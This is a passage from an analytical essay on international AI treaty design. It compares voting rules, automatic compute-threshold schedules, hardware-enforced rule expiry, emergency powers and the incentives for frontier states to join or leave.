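Both changes pass under tacit acceptance, but the opt-outs have very different effects. By objecting, B frees its developers from the new test. A might then object too, because its companies would otherwise bear a cost that their main rivals avoid, and the stricter rule would bind only the ten states with no leading developers. The four states that object to the looser annex can keep the old one at home, but they have no frontier models to test. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, developers would need less than half as much after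 the eight-month delay to reach the capability that the drafters had in mind.

Weighted votes would not help the smaller states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes secure processors that enforce agreed rules inside AI chips, predicts that major states would demand enough votes to block changes alone. Otherwise the other states could combine against one of them, for example by restricting a type of chip that only its companies use. If a change needs k votes out of n, a state can block it with n − k + 1 votes (the paper gives n − k, which is one too few). In the example, suppose each of the ten smaller states has one vote and a change needs two thirds. A and B would then each need eleven votes to have a veto. That makes 32 votes in total, with 22 needed to pass a change, so A and B could pass anything they agreed on with their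 combined 22 votes.

Under any two-thirds rule, two frontier states that can each block a decision can also pass one together, because if each holds more than a third of the votes, together they hold more than two thirds. A double majority is fairer because it gives each frontier state a veto without letting the two impose rules on everyone else.

### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

The treaty could require eight votes to tighten the annex and ten to loosen it, including the votes of both frontier states in each case. The looser annex would then fail with eight votes, but B could still veto the stricter one. If tightening required the vote of only one frontier state, the stricter annex would pass, and B would again have a reason to leave.

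It may be better to change what happens when governments disagree. The annex could lower the threshold automatically every six months, in line with the estimated fall in the computing needed to reach a given capability. The first step would lower it from 10^26 to about 5.8 × 10^25, unless ten states including A and B voted to stop it. The first big cut in CFCs under the Montreal Protocol was protected in a similar way. B could not stop the schedule alone, but A or any three states could keep it going. B would know this before signing. It would give up less than it seems to, though, because the falling threshold would only keep covering models of about the same capability. Adding a new test would still need B's consent.

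A schedule can also be wrong. If the computing needed fell only twofold a year, the threshold would be 3.4 times stricter than intended after three years. Even an accurate schedule would lower the threshold to 10^24 in a little over four years, and by then far more developers could reach it. Governments would need a way to correct the rate, and eventually to replace computing with a better measure of danger.

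The hardware proposal puts more pressure on a reluctant state. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months. New rules would need every major state's signature, but a majority could extend the old ones. If governments did neither, the chips would lock or fall back to a restrictive setting. Russia could accept having no agreement in the autonomous weapons talks, but under this proposal a deadlock could stop its own chips. With three signatories, two could blackmail the third by refusing an extension until it gave way. Nobody has yet built the secure chips on the necessary scale, and without them a frontier state could ignore the expiry date.

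*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers rules that can only become looser. These might suit a treaty signed after a serious accident, when governments could ban nearly all large training runs and then add exceptions as they learned which were safe. They would work poorly for a treaty that starts out permissive, because governments could not tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger.

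If tightening and loosening the rules require different voting thresholds, someone must also decide which of the two a proposed change does. Replacing an old test with a new one may tighten the rules for some models and loosen them for others. A government could also bundle a popular new test with a higher computing threshold, which loosens the rules, and call the whole package a tightening. The treaty could require separate votes on each part of a package and apply the higher voting threshold in doubtful cases.

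### Emergencies and experts

A meeting every six months would be too slow if evaluators found a dangerous ability in a model that a company was about to release. The thirty-day power in the superintelligence treaty is meant for such cases. It would allow a quick response without giving the technical body permanent control, but if confirmation needed both frontier states, B could wait thirty days and let the change lapse. A month might be long enough to examine one model or arrange a compromise, but not to establish a lasting standard that B opposes. The treaty should also bar the technical body from reissuing a lapsed change without new evidence, so that it can't get around the time limit.

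The opposite default would keep an emergency change in force unless eight states rejected it. That would be safer in a real emergency, but a false alarm might force companies to leave expensive data centres idle. Frontier states would probably accept this default only for a short list of dangers that the treaty defined in advance.

Experts could do some of the routine work, such as measuring how fast algorithms are improving and checking whether a test still works. But choosing between compute thresholds of 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP also involves judging how much risk is acceptable, which governments should do themselves. Experts or officials with the power to update a rule also may not use it. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold but apparently never has.

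The case for delegation is stronger for the tests. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science in which small changes to a prompt can significantly alter a model's score. They also quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Governments could put the subjects of the tests in the annex and leave the procedures to a separate document, as ICAO does with its instructions on dangerous cargo. But because the science is unsettled, a state whose company fails a test may see the experts' choice of procedure as political. Both frontier states would so want a say in appointing the experts, and a dispute over appointments could leave nobody in charge of the emergency power.

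### Would the frontier states join?

The most obvious objection is that frontier states will refuse to join a body that can outvote them. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed partly for this reason. The United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, with no state able to veto the punishment of violators. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the view that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. On the same view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

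An agreement could let frontier states veto new duties but not checks on the duties they have already accepted. A state might give up its veto over inspections at home because its rival would lose the same veto. This bargain could work without trust, but only if each state fears the other's cheating more than it dislikes being inspected. It would be harder to arrange if one state were far ahead in AI, because that state would have more secrets to lose.

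Even with vetoes, one member's exit could undo the benefit. The hardware proposal includes a simple model of two rival blocs. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If the bloc that breaks the agreement first wins three times out of four, it can expect 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, before allowing for catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 11%, assuming the agreement would prevent one. The paper's figure is similar, at 10%. A government that put the risk at 2% would be tempted to leave, so the agreement's stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on the voting rule.

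The treaty can reduce the advantage of leaving first. If inspectors detected a violation quickly and the other frontier state could then suspend its own obligations, the violator would gain only a short lead. But a right to suspend could also let a misunderstanding destroy the treaty, so the accused state should have a brief chance to explain. The superintelligence treaty would require a departing state to surrender its chips, but eleven states could hardly enforce that against a nuclear power.

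Legislatures may refuse to approve an agreement even after governments sign it. The Clinton administration signed a 1994 agreement on seabed mining that guaranteed the United States a seat on the governing council and let groups of states block decisions. The Senate has never approved it. Forethought blames the absence of weighted voting, but senators have also objected to royalties and to the loss of sovereignty.

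A legislature could approve a range in advance, such as any threshold between 10^24 and 10^26 operations and any test within a few named subjects. Governments could then revise the annex within that range without a new law each time. This would help with tacit acceptance, because several governments found even ten months too short for parliamentary approval of the health amendments. In the United States, Congress would probably have to write the range into a statute, because the methyl bromide case raised doubts about letting an international body change American law.

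Small states have the opposite complaint, that vetoes for A and B would make an existing inequality permanent. Hatz notes that critics have said the same of the nuclear regime. Völkerrechtsblog argues for equal votes in the main organs to give poorer countries some leverage over the leading AI powers, and WAICO's two-thirds rule gives them that leverage. The double majority in the example is a compromise, because any five of the ten smaller states can together block a change, much as developing countries can under the ozone treaty.

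A veto alone may not persuade a country without AI companies to accept inspections and trade controls. Forethought proposes reserving 10% of the joint project's equity for countries that obey the project's limits on training, with half of that divided equally among them. If about 190 countries qualified, each equal share would be less than 0.03% of the project's equity, so access to models and computing power would probably matter more to them.

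It would also help to define the privileged states by a test that other countries can meet, instead of naming them in the treaty. The Security Council still has the permanent members that its founders chose in 1945, while the list of frontier states could change within a few years. But if the test were the size of the largest model trained on a country's territory, a government could gain a veto by helping its companies train a bigger one.
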